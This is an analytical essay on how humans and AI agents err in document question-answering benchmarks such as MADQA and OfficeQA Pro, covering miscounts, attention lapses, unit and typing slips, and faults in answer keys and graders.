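A person can understand every word of a question, open the right page and still give the wrong value. They may give a date instead of a length of time, overlook the largest amount in a list, miscount, or mistype a digit. An agent that runs code avoids some of these mistakes, but code helps much less with choosing the right number.

### Durations

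One MADQA question asked how long it took for deaths to decrease after public transportation started. The participant found the correct dates but answered with a calendar year instead of the time between them. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* labels this a "temporal reasoning failure", but nothing in the answer suggests a failed calculation. Suppose, with invented dates, that buses began running in 2015 and deaths fell in 2018. Someone who answers "2018" may never have tried to subtract, whereas someone who answers "four years" has understood the question but miscalculated.

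A person who checked that the answer was a length of time would see that "2018" is wrong, but would have to repeat the calculation to see that "four years" is also wrong.

MADQA's format may make people more likely to answer with a date when the question asks for a duration, though no one has tested this. Its rules require answers to use words or numbers that appear on the supporting pages, so people can usually copy what they find. Durations and totals don't fit this rule well, because the pages may contain only the numbers needed to work them out. After copying the answers to several earlier questions, a person might also copy a year instead of calculating the duration.

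People who do calculate can be off by one if they confuse the time between two dates with the number of days or years in a period. These examples are invented:

| Question | Correct answer | Off-by-one answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge opened on 3 March and closed on 10 March. How many days after the opening did it close? | 7 | 8 |
| A fair opened every day from 3 to 10 March. On how many days was it open? | 8 | 7 |
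| A law passed in 2014 and ended in 2019. How many years after it passed did it end? | 5 | 6 |
| An agency wrote a report for each year from 2014 to 2019. How many reports did it write? | 6 | 5 |

Subtraction gives the right answer for the bridge and the law. For the fair and the reports, the person has to add one, because both the first and last day or year count. A person could also forget to add one in MADQA's question about Minnesota's excess permit revenue from 2014 to 2019. The difference between the years is five, but the total needs six yearly figures.

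Subtracting years can also be imprecise. Events in 2015 and 2018 could be just over two years apart (December to January) or almost four (January to December). "Three years" is only an approximation, and a careful person would look for the months.

### Rankings

Another MADQA question asked for the largest penalty in a legal case. The participant found the right document but reported the second-largest penalty. The MADQA team suspects the participant was skimming. Someone who misses only the largest penalty while skimming would report the second-largest.

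Suppose a document lists 12 different penalties, and a reader has a 5% chance of skipping each one, independently of the others. The reader then reports the largest penalty they noticed:

| Reported penalty | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.95 | 95% |
| Second-largest | 0.05 × 0.95 | 4.75% |
| Third-largest or lower | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |

The reader gets the question wrong 5% of the time, and 95% of those wrong answers are the second-largest penalty. The length of the list makes almost no difference, because skipping a small penalty doesn't change the answer.

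This mistake is hard to notice afterwards because the second-largest penalty is a real amount from the right case. A second look would cut the chance of missing the largest from 5% to 0.25% if the two looks were independent, but they often won't be. If the largest amount is in a footnote, someone who ignored the footnotes the first time will probably ignore them again. Listing every amount before comparing them would at least show the reader which parts of the document they had covered.

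### Counts

Skipping items causes more errors in counting than in ranking because every skipped item changes the count. If the same reader had to count the 12 penalties, they would notice all of them only 54% of the time (0.95¹²), miss one 34% of the time, and miss more than one the remaining 12% of the time. Most wrong counts would therefore be off by one, and people made errors of this size in MERRIN, the web-search benchmark.

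Wang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of MERRIN's five students into four types. They published only percentages, but these fit 14 wrong answers, the same number implied by the students' overall score:

| Type of mistake | Share | Likely number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | 43% | 6 | Counting one album cover too many or too few |
| Right source, wrong detail | 29% | 4 | A value from the wrong moment in a video |
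| Partial or imprecise answer | 14% | 2 | "Conservation law" instead of "conservation of charge" |
| Other | 14% | 2 | A completely wrong answer |

Reclassifying one of the 14 mistakes would change a category's share by about seven percentage points. If 6 of the 14 are wrong counts, the true share among similar mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. These students miscounted several times, but the sample is too small to establish that miscounting is people's most common mistake in web research.

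The mix of errors also depends on the questions, since a benchmark with many counting questions will produce many counting errors. MERRIN's guidelines for question writers suggested asking for visual details such as a colour, a count or an arrangement. Most MADQA questions involve no counting, so its mix of errors could be very different.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people generally found the right source but failed to get precise information from it. About 10 of the 14 mistakes were wrong counts or details, which supports this conclusion. The student who answered "conservation law" was also close, and could have caught the problem by asking which law.

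### Choosing between similar figures

OfficeQA Pro's human test involved harder calculations than MADQA's. The three participants first searched the whole collection of US Treasury bulletins, then answered the same 30 questions again with the pages they needed. Although they had helped write the benchmark, none of them answered questions they had written or reviewed. *OfficeQA Pro* compares their results with the average of three agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview:

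| Condition | People's accuracy | People's time per question | Agents' accuracy | Agents' time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages supplied | 51.1% | 19.2 minutes | 71.1% | 5.3 minutes |
| Whole collection | 34.6% | 31.4 minutes | 50.0% | 15.4 minutes |

These scores count only answers that match the correct number exactly. The agents worked from the original PDFs. When they instead received text and tables that software had extracted from the PDFs, they scored 72.2% with the correct pages and 56.7% with the whole collection.

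Even with the right pages, people got only about half the questions right. They had already seen the questions in the search test, which should have helped, and they spent an average of 19 minutes on each, so they were not simply rushing.

Their most common mistake was choosing a figure that was slightly different from the one the question asked for. For example, someone used the total for "Public Debt Securities", which includes debt that bears no interest, instead of "Total interest-bearing Public Debt". This resembles the confusion between the two scientists in MADQA, except that a reader of financial tables may face dozens of near matches on one page.

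People also made mistakes with units. One question asked for an amount in millions of dollars, and the correct answer was 19,519,306. Someone answered 19.519 trillion, which is nearly the same amount of money. But a scorer that ignores units would compare 19.519 with 19,519,306, which differ by a factor of about a million. Converted to millions, the answer is 19,519,000, which is still 306 million dollars too low because of rounding. The instructions required full precision, so the person would have had to fix both the unit and the rounding to get credit.

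A few mistakes were typing errors. One person entered 0.8525 instead of 0.88525, leaving out an 8. That answer is 3.7% too low, so it would count as correct if the benchmark accepted answers within 5%, but not within 1%. *OfficeQA Pro* tried several tolerances as well as exact matching. A wider tolerance accepts small slips like this one, but it can also accept an answer taken from the wrong row of a table if the two rows have similar values.

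### Why people did so much better in MADQA

People scored 99.4% on MADQA when they had the correct pages, almost twice the human score on OfficeQA Pro. The difference is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of 30 questions, but the two benchmarks involve different kinds of work.

In MADQA, people can usually copy a short answer from a single page. OfficeQA Pro's questions often require several values and a calculation, sometimes with outside information such as an inflation index, and its tables have nested headings, footnotes and units that change. Finding a restaurant's founding year takes one number, but calculating a statistic from 12 monthly figures means choosing and copying all 12 correctly.

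MADQA's scoring is also less strict than that of *OfficeQA Pro*, which uses exact matching and fails an answer for a small difference in rounding or format. MADQA's AI grader accepts answers that mean the same as the one in the key, even if the format differs slightly, so it might accept "19.519 trillion". But it rejects answers with missing units that change the size of a number, such as "50" instead of "$50 million".

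The claim in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* that perfect retrieval eliminates human reasoning errors therefore applies to questions like MADQA's, where people can mostly read the answer off the page, but not to financial analysis. Searching reduced people's scores by similar amounts in both tests, 17.2 points in MADQA and 16.5 in OfficeQA Pro, but people made more mistakes in OfficeQA Pro once they had the pages. The similar drops may be a coincidence, since the collections, search tools and participants were all different.

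A score near 100% on an oracle test shows that the questions are easy to answer from the right pages. A score of 51% could mean that the questions are hard, the scoring is strict or the answer key has faults, and the benchmark team would have to look at the wrong answers to find out which.

### How often people miscopy numbers

Research on data entry gives a rough idea of how common errors like 0.8525 are. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* compared software with manual copying of lung-function results from medical records. Manual copying produced 6 errors in 1,100 entries (0.5%). Five were typing errors, in two record numbers, two test dates and one height. The sixth listed a male patient as female. The study attributes the low rate in part to double entry and to having someone familiar with such records do the copying.

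In double entry, someone types all the data twice, and software flags any differences. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* used this method at four sites and found errors in 0.02% to 2.12% of entries before correction. At the site with the highest rate, 22,479 errors were in the records of 678 people, an average of 33 each, while the other 855 people's records had none. Independent slips would have left errors in nearly every record, so many of these errors probably had a shared cause, such as someone skipping a page or entering a whole column in the wrong place.

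People make more mistakes when they build something from the numbers. Across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone on spreadsheets, an average of 3.9% of cells contained an error. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* warns against applying laboratory rates uncritically to spreadsheets in real use, because the conditions differ.

Error rates can be much higher when people have to decide which information to copy. For a systematic review, researchers extract results from many journal articles and combine them. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which people extracting data alone had an error rate of about 30%, regardless of experience. In the paper's own pilot data, however, less experienced people made more errors, and numerical results were the most error-prone.

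| Task | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| Copying lung-function results, with double entry | 0.5% of entries |
| Entering study data at four sites, before correction | 0.02–2.12% of entries |
| Building a spreadsheet in a laboratory study | 3.9% of cells |
| Extracting data from journal articles | 30%, counting any small discrepancy |

These rates are not directly comparable, especially because the last one includes very small discrepancies. But they fit the OfficeQA Pro results, where people chose the wrong figure more often than they mistyped the right one.

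A single wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero, according to *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011). In an experiment with 197 undergraduates, checking entries by eye against the original paper sheets left 28 times as many errors as double entry with automatic checks.

A benchmark could ask people to type each numerical answer twice, or let them paste it from a calculator. Either method would remove some typing errors from the human score, but would also make the test less like ordinary office work. Neither would catch a wrongly chosen figure, because the person would still type or paste the wrong number.

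### What running code changes

An agent that runs code can store a number and use it in the next step without retyping it. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that its agents never made typing errors like 0.8525. A program can also check every row of a table to find the largest value or count the entries, so it won't skip one because it is tired. These advantages depend on the table being complete and on the agent asking for the right calculation:

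| Mistake | Does running code prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Dropping a digit while retyping a number | Yes, if the program passes the number on directly |
| Overlooking the largest value in a table | Yes, if the table has every row |
| Miscounting objects in a picture or video | Not by itself, because the agent must recognise each object first |
| Adding or omitting a day or year | Only if the agent knows whether to include both ends |
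| Choosing a similar but wrong figure | No |
| Answering in the wrong unit | Only if the agent gives the program the right unit |

MADQA's basic agents can't use code, so they have to compare amounts and subtract dates themselves. MADQA also tested three models with agents that wrote programs to search the documents, and all three scored lower than with keyword search. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 82.2% to 73.8%. The program-writing agents also worked from extracted text instead of page images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code on calculations, but it suggests that arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

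Agents can also copy numbers wrongly before any calculation starts. Software has to turn a scanned table into text before a program can use it, and it may misread a digit or shift a column. In one table from a 1950 Treasury bulletin, the extraction software got two monthly figures wrong. *OfficeQA Pro* attributes a failure rate of 40–50% to such problems when agents worked from the original PDFs. People looking at the same pages could see the blurry digits and the layout, and did not have this problem.

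After finding the numbers, both agents and people have difficulty choosing between similar ones. In OfficeQA Pro, agents sometimes used a figure with a slightly different definition, or took the first plausible value although a later bulletin had revised it. They also chose unsuitable formulas, such as the sample variance when the question needed the population variance. A program will calculate either without error, giving a sample variance of 4 and a population variance of about 2.7 for the values 2, 4 and 6.

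*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other kinds of data work. The study tested seven models on 1,514 tasks involving files, databases, documents and web pages, and agents could run code in every task. When agents looked at the data and still answered wrongly, they had usually selected the wrong part of it or misread a document, and had rarely made an arithmetic error.

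Requiring a table's label to match the question exactly would prevent some of these mistakes, but it can also exclude good evidence. One task was to determine whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, answered correctly after four model calls. In a version with a separate checking step, the checker rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud. After 41 calls, the system reported that it could not determine the answer.

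GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the tasks without using any tool, although it was instructed to calculate values from the data. Across all seven models, 7% of the answers given without tools were right, compared with 44% of those given after the agent had looked at the data.

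## Attention: lapses, fatigue and the build-up of small error rates

Brief lapses of attention could explain several of the errors described so far. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* attributes such errors to "attention fatigue", which implies that people's attention failed because they were tired. But a rested person can also miss a word on the first question. The published results are consistent with occasional lapses, but they do not show that people made more errors as they tired.

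### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason classified errors by whether the person had the right plan. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, summarises Reason's version. In a slip, someone has the right plan but does the wrong thing, such as typing 0.8525 instead of 0.88525. In a lapse, they leave out a step, such as adding up only five of six yearly figures. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when someone looks for a bridge opening because they think "act" means a deed.

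People often catch slips when they recheck their work, but they may miss a mistake even after several checks, because the answer fits what they think the question means.

The six MADQA examples can be sorted this way, though some could belong to either group:

| What the person did | Slip or lapse if they | Mistake if they | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the allowed pants | Read the "not" but lost track of it | Never noticed the "not" | Unclear |
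| Did not find the normal sodium range | Meant to look for it but forgot | Did not realise they needed it | Unclear |
| Named the Certifying Scientist | Copied the wrong one of two names | Thought the two roles were the same | Mistake |
| Described a bridge opening | Knew that "act" meant a law but entered the wrong note | Thought that "act" meant a deed | Mistake |
| Gave a year instead of a duration | Forgot to subtract the dates | Thought the question asked when deaths fell | Lapse |
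| Gave the second-largest penalty | Overlooked the largest | Thought the largest did not count | Slip or lapse |

The pants answer is especially hard to classify. Missing the word "not" would be a failure of attention, but the participant would then have followed a sensible plan for the wrong question. The MADQA team could have settled many such cases by showing participants their wrong answers soon after the test and asking what they had meant to do.

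People can overlook a short word even when they aren't tired. In Kelly and Boring's course, students read phrases such as "Paris in the the spring". The second "the" is easy to miss because readers expect the usual wording.

### Error rates for single actions

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in work where an error could cause an accident. According to Kelly and Boring, people typically get between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 actions wrong. Under poor conditions the rate can be 1 in 10 or higher, and with exceptionally good performance it can be 1 in 10,000 or lower.

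The course includes SPAR-H, a method that starts with a 1% chance of misdiagnosing a problem and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes an error more or less likely. Some of its factors are:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| Moderately complex problem | 2 |
| Highly complex problem | 5 |
| Little experience or training | 10 |
| Reduced fitness for work, which can include fatigue | 5 |

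For a moderately complex problem, the estimate is 2% (0.01 × 2) if the person is fit for work and 10% (0.01 × 2 × 5) if they are not. These factors are meant for nuclear plant operators, so they cannot predict errors in document search. They are also uncertain for nuclear plants. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, warn that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect regulators' decisions.

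The image study by Kang and colleagues gives an error rate from a setting closer to MADQA's. Each online participant had eight attention checks, simple tasks that anyone concentrating should pass. Of the 100 people in the final online sample, 84 passed all eight and 16 failed one or two, so the group failed between 16 and 32 of 800 checks, or 2–4%. The rate among everyone who started was probably higher, because the team excluded people who failed more than two.

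### How small error rates add up

Answering a MADQA question takes at least five steps. The person has to understand the question, write a query, choose a page, find the answer on it and type it in. Suppose they slip on 2% of steps, each slip is independent of the others, and any slip makes the answer wrong. The chance of getting all five steps right is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so 9.6% of the answers are wrong. For an error rate *p* and *n* steps, the formula is:

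Share of wrong answers = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

People answered 17.2% of MADQA's questions incorrectly. Someone who slips on only 1% of steps would still miss about that share of questions if each took 19 steps, as would someone who slips on 2% if each took nine. Slips did not cause all 86 errors, since some came from misunderstanding the question.

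A distracted person is more likely to make several slips on the same question, so slips are not fully independent. Suppose someone slips on 1% of steps in nine out of ten questions, but on 11% in the tenth, when they are distracted. Their average is still 2%, but they get 8.8% of five-step questions wrong instead of the 9.6% expected if slips were independent, because some slips fall on questions they had already got wrong. Half of their wrong answers come from the 10% of questions on which they were distracted.

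People also notice and correct some of their slips. If they correct half, the share of wrong answers in the five-step example falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. They are more likely to catch a misspelled query, which may return nothing useful, than a number from the wrong row of a table, which looks like any other answer.

Dependence matters more when one action is supposed to make up for the failure of another. In an example from Kelly and Boring, an operator can prevent an accident by closing either of two valves. The operator has a 1% chance of failing to close the first valve and, after that failure, a 50% chance of failing to close the second, so the chance that both stay open is 0.5%. If each valve had an independent 1% chance of staying open, the chance would be 0.01%. Dependence weakens self-checks in the same way, because people may repeat the error.

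### Attention over time

Psychologists often study sustained attention with long, monotonous tasks. In one, people press a key for nearly every item shown on a screen but must not press it for a rare one. As these tasks go on, people tend to perform worse and think more about other things. Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, call both patterns "pervasive".

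The decline can begin within minutes. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) cite a large military study that linked worse performance to more mind-wandering during a 20-minute task. They then looked for the same pattern in 310 undergraduates who did a 10-minute version online.

A MADQA batch takes about 80 minutes at people's average speed, so there is more time for attention to decline. But searching documents is more varied than pressing a key, because people choose their own queries and each question is new. These experiments make fatigue plausible in MADQA, but they don't show how large its effect would be.

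According to *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, people's minds generally wander more when a task is easier, although some studies have found the opposite. If the general pattern applies to document search, people could get easy questions wrong because they don't have to concentrate on them.

### Is there evidence of fatigue in MADQA?

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* mentions attention fatigue twice. One mention is about the questions that people missed but Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, where 64% of the human errors were comprehension failures. The other is about the 24 questions that people missed but at least 70% of the models answered correctly.

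Neither result shows that people were tired. If people had lapsed on 5% of the questions, at a constant rate throughout a batch, they would have made about 25 errors in 500 questions, many of them on questions that models usually answer correctly. People could also miss such questions because they lack the knowledge, as may have happened with the two scientists. Comprehension failures can have many causes besides tiredness.

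Accuracy fell from 86% on answers given within a minute to 68% on those that took more than ten, but this could reflect differences in difficulty rather than fatigue. The clock restarts with each question, so a ten-minute answer may have been the first in its batch. Suppose rested people get 90% of easy questions right in one minute each and 65% of hard questions right in 12 minutes each. Their quick answers will be more accurate than their slow ones even if they never tire.

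The overall relation between time and accuracy is weak. When the team calculated the Kuiper statistic with response times instead of the number of searches, people's score was 12.5. If accuracy were unrelated to time, chance would produce a score at least that high about one time in five. The 68% accuracy on the slowest answers may also be based on few answers, since half of all answers took two minutes or less. If 25 answers took more than ten minutes, for example, 17 of them would be correct, only three or four fewer than people's average accuracy would predict.

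The quick answers are better evidence of lapses. About one in seven was wrong, although people probably answered that quickly only when a question seemed easy. Some of these people may have been rushing. Tired people may also rush to finish, so fatigue could reduce the accuracy of quick answers rather than slow ones.

### How the logs could test for fatigue

MADQA's logs would allow a more direct test. Researchers could check whether accuracy fell during each batch of 25 questions after allowing for their difficulty, using a model such as:

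log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × position

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and position runs from 1 to 25. Difficulty could be the share of AI models that missed the question, although people and models may find different questions hard. *a* can vary between people to allow for differences in skill. If *c* is clearly below zero, people became less accurate as the batch went on.

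A question's position in the sequence is only a rough measure of tiredness, since someone may have had lunch after question 12. The time stamps would show long pauses, so researchers could use the time since the last long pause instead. Practice could also hide fatigue, because people should improve as they learn the search commands and the documents, and this could cancel out a decline in attention.

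With 500 answers, the test would detect only a large effect. The estimated change in accuracy from the first question to the last would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a fall from 85% to 79%, and finding no clear decline would not rule out fatigue.

A simpler test would use the 24 questions that most models got right. If fatigue caused people's errors on them, most of these questions should have come late in a batch. If fatigue played no part, about half would fall in the second half of their batches, and the chance of 17 or more falling there would be about 3%. Both tests work best if the questions were in random order, so that hard or easy ones were not grouped at the end.

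A smaller effect could be detectable in the data from Kang and colleagues. The 120 people who answered two-option questions worked through eight blocks of 30 and rated their workload after each block. With 3,600 answers per block, the margin is roughly 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect a modest decline if different people saw the viewing conditions in different orders.

### Ways to reduce lapses

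Attention checks help a team find careless participants, but they don't stop careful ones from lapsing. Excluding people who fail the checks raises the human score and makes the sample less typical, so a team should report how many people it excluded and, ideally, the score with and without them.

Paying for accuracy may help people who are rushing, but it made little difference in the Moses illusion experiments. People can't correct an error they haven't noticed, even if they would earn more by doing so.

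Breaks should help if accuracy declines during a batch, but no one has yet shown such a decline for MADQA. A team could test whether breaks help by giving a random half of the participants a break after 12 questions. It could also record the time of day, since Kelly and Boring describe people as less reliable while they warm up in the morning and when they are worn out at the end of the day.

MADQA's instructions tell people to read the question carefully at the start but do not tell them to reread it before they submit an answer. If rereading takes five seconds, doing it for all 500 questions would add only about 42 minutes to some 27 hours of work. It could help someone notice that they had listed the allowed pants or given a year instead of a duration, but it would not reveal a larger penalty elsewhere in the document.

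People in the image study did better when they had also seen the question beforehand, which gives some indirect support for keeping the question in mind. But the experiment was designed to test whether it helps to know what to look for, so it doesn't show whether people catch errors by rereading.

Independent double entry catches slips that a person misses in their own work. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, call it laborious but the gold standard for transferring data from paper to a computer. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* compares its own error rate of 0.5% with a reported 10% for copying data by hand via paper, though double entry may not explain the whole difference.

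For MADQA, two people could answer each question separately, and a third could examine any disagreement. This would double the 27 hours of work, not counting the third person's time, and the result would no longer measure how well one person performs. This check would also miss more errors than the average error rate suggests, because both people are more likely to get the hard questions wrong. If each person gets 17% of the questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 2.9%. But if half of the questions are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a rate of 29%, both will be wrong on 4.3%.

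The two people also each have to start from the question rather than from the same page. Kelly and Boring's course includes a hospital case from 1991 in which a physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and entered its settings into a radiation machine. He and a doctor confirmed that the machine's printout matched the chart, and the treatment began. Then an observer asked how long it would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, the physicist said more than 400 seconds, and the disagreement led them to the error.

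Someone who checks a MADQA answer only against the cited page could miss that the page comes from the wrong report, because the number may still match. A second person who searches for the answer independently is more likely to find the right one.

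## Telling human error from a faulty answer key or grader

A wrong mark means only that a person's answer did not match the answer key, or that the grader thought it didn't. Apart from a few blanks, all 86 human errors in MADQA are mismatches of this kind, and some of the people behind them may have been right. Suppose a question asks for a city's parks budget in 2018, the key gives $4.2 million and a person types $4.6 million. There are several possible causes:

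| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Human error | The person read the 2019 column |
| Wrong key | The question writer read the 2017 column, and $4.6 million is correct |
| Ambiguous question | The planned budget was $4.2 million and the final one $4.6 million |
| Grader error | The key also accepts $4.6 million, but the grader overlooked it |

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents a tool for finding faults in agent benchmarks, includes the environment (the software and files used in the test) as another possible source of faults. In document search, for example, the text extracted from a page may be so garbled that no query can find the page.

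### Answering again without seeing the key

The most direct check is to have two new people answer the question from the documents, without seeing the key, the first person's answer or its mark. Their answers suggest a cause:

| New answers | Likely cause | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Both $4.2 million | Human error | Whether the report also supports $4.6 million |
| Both $4.6 million | Wrong key | Which column is for 2018 |
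| One of each | Ambiguous question, or a mistake by one of the new people | Whether the report supports both |

Grader errors are easier to find, because someone only has to compare the typed answer with the key.

The new people should not see the key because it could influence them. Someone who knows that the expected answer is $4.2 million may look for that figure and stop when they find it. Experts in the relevant fields scored 65% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, or 74% after the GPQA team discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. By then, the experts had seen the question writer's answer and explanation, so some may have deferred to a wrong key. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), other experts reviewed worked solutions to GPQA questions. The team marked seven questions as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers.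 For several of the seven, one of the original experts had also expressed doubt.

OpenAI checked the answer key for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it released in 2024, by having a new person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions without seeing the key. The person's answers disagreed with the key on 5.6% of them. After inspecting these disagreements, OpenAI attributed half to the person or the grader and half to faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradicted each other. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether AI models repeat common misconceptions, estimated that people would dispute its verdicts on 2–6% of questions and warned that this could explain very small differences between models' scores.

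### Settling disputes against the source

When a person's answer differs from the key, an adjudicator has to open the source document and decide which answer it supports. The adjudicator should see the answers in random order, without knowing which is the key, and record the page and wording used to decide.

One adjudicator may not be enough, because reviewers can disagree about whether a failure mark is wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models classified each attempt as a genuine failure, grader error, broken task or unclear. Two groups of people independently did the same for 104 of them, including all 74 on which the AI models' labels differed. One group judged 20.2% of the 104 failure marks wrong, and the other 13.5%. The corresponding figures for the AI models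 were 13.5% and 7.7%. Without screenshots, the AI models identified about 40% fewer grader errors, so reviewers also need to see what happened during the attempt.

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each blame the person in 80% of cases. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

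The two human groups in the study by Dong and colleagues agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, on a set that deliberately included the disputed cases. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which reviewed a benchmark for building data pipelines, reviewers reached 0.851 on a random sample when deciding whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Ambiguity still required judgement, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an instruction is unclear, just as they might about whether "act" in MADQA's Pennsylvania question could fairly mean a deed.

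If the adjudicator changes the key, the team has to rescore every person and agent. If the question is ambiguous, the team can accept both answers or drop it for everyone. Changing only the mark that prompted the review would give the person who received it an unfair advantage.

### How MADQA's team checked its key

The MADQA team had 20 candidate question writers work on the same documents. The team gave GPT-5 the pages each writer had listed as evidence, then checked by hand the questions GPT-5 answered incorrectly. Only writers with no errors in this review went on to write for the benchmark.

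After assembling a first version, the team reviewed the questions that no model, or no person, had answered correctly. It replaced fewer than 1%, mostly because of typing errors, and extended the accepted answers for fewer than 5%, mostly by adding optional context. If these percentages refer to all 2,250 questions, the team replaced at most 22 questions and extended the accepted answers for at most 112.

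*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* does not make clear whether a question qualified for review when either people or models missed it, or only when both did. If both had to miss it, the team would not have reviewed the 24 questions that people missed but most models got right. The key is probably correct for most of those, since the answers of at least 12 models matched it. The paper describes its six examples of human error as genuine mistakes, not faults in the key, but doesn't explain how the team established this.

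The oracle condition provides better evidence that the key is right. At most 13 of the 500 answers from people who received the correct pages contradicted it. But those pages came from the key, so if a question writer had used the wrong year's report, people in the oracle condition would have received the same report and probably given the same wrong answer. Someone who searched and found the right report would have been marked wrong, and the sorting rule would have classified their answer as a retrieval failure.

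The list of supporting pages can also be incomplete. When the same evidence appeared in several places, the guidelines told writers to list only the first or most plausible one. If a person misread an unlisted copy, the error would therefore be counted as a retrieval or navigation failure instead of a comprehension failure.

Outsiders cannot check the test key because Reasoning with Machines Lab's *MADQA Dataset*, the benchmark's download page, hides those answers. They could estimate how often the key is wrong by checking the 200 development questions, whose answers are public.

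### Why a review of failures is not enough

A review of failures misses any wrong key that someone happened to match. Suppose a person answers 500 questions and gets 400 right marks and 100 wrong ones. Because of faults in the key, 10 of the wrong marks belong to correct answers, and 4 of the right marks belong to incorrect answers that made the same mistake as the key:

| Marks reviewed | Correct answers after review | Score |
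|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80.0% |
| Wrong marks only | 410 | 82.0% |
| All marks | 406 | 81.2% |

Reviewing only the wrong marks can raise a score but never lower it.

The bias is larger if a question qualifies for review only when everyone misses it. Suppose each of 17 models has a 5% chance of matching a particular wrong key. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%, which would keep the question out of the review. Testing more models would make the review less likely to find the fault. If the key to a yes-or-no question is wrong, at least one model would almost certainly match it.

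*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) shows how faulty human labels can affect published scores. It examined 46 cases in which at least one of two AI models disagreed with human labels on texts about the minimum wage. Many of the human labels were wrong, and in a few cases neither the person nor the model was right. The study raised its estimates of the models' accuracy to 91% and 87.5%. It did not check the cases where models and people agreed, so its suggestion that shared errors were very rare or absent is plausible but untested.

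Checking a random sample of answers marked right would help correct the bias. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checked AI-written medical claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Experts reviewed 100 of these claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found five that were wrong. All five were close to the truth. One, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The sample deliberately included claims that a second AI judge had disputed. The error rate was 27.3% among those and 2.2% among randomly chosen claims. After adjusting for this mix, the study estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Disputed answers are therefore a good place to look for errors, but their error rate is a poor estimate of the rate among other answers.

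Reviewers can also sample questions without looking at anyone's score. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of knowledge about British public health advice, estimated from a random sample of 800 questions that 5.5% were ambiguous or invalid. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, contain errors.

For MADQA, checking 100 randomly chosen answers that were marked right would take one person about five and a half hours at the participants' average speed. Finding no faults in those marks would still be consistent with a fault rate of up to about 3%.

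### How MADQA's grader works

About half of the answers match an accepted answer exactly, and MADQA counts these as correct. An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rest with each accepted answer. The team had first tried a measure of how closely the spelling of two answers matches. When people reviewed answers that had received no credit under this measure, they found that 35% were correct.

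The team then compared the AI grader's decisions with people's and revised the grader's instructions several times. On answers not used for these revisions, agreement rose from 82% to 90%. The final kappa was 0.88, excluding exact matches, which would have inflated agreement. This kappa penalizes confusing "correct" with "incorrect" four times as heavily as confusing either with "partly correct".

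Kappa does not show whether the grader is too strict or too generous. That requires two other figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects.

In the team's check of 200 answers, the grader had 98% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so it rejected about 2% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones.

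### Correcting a score for grader error

The observed score includes correct answers that the grader accepts and wrong answers that it accepts by mistake:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

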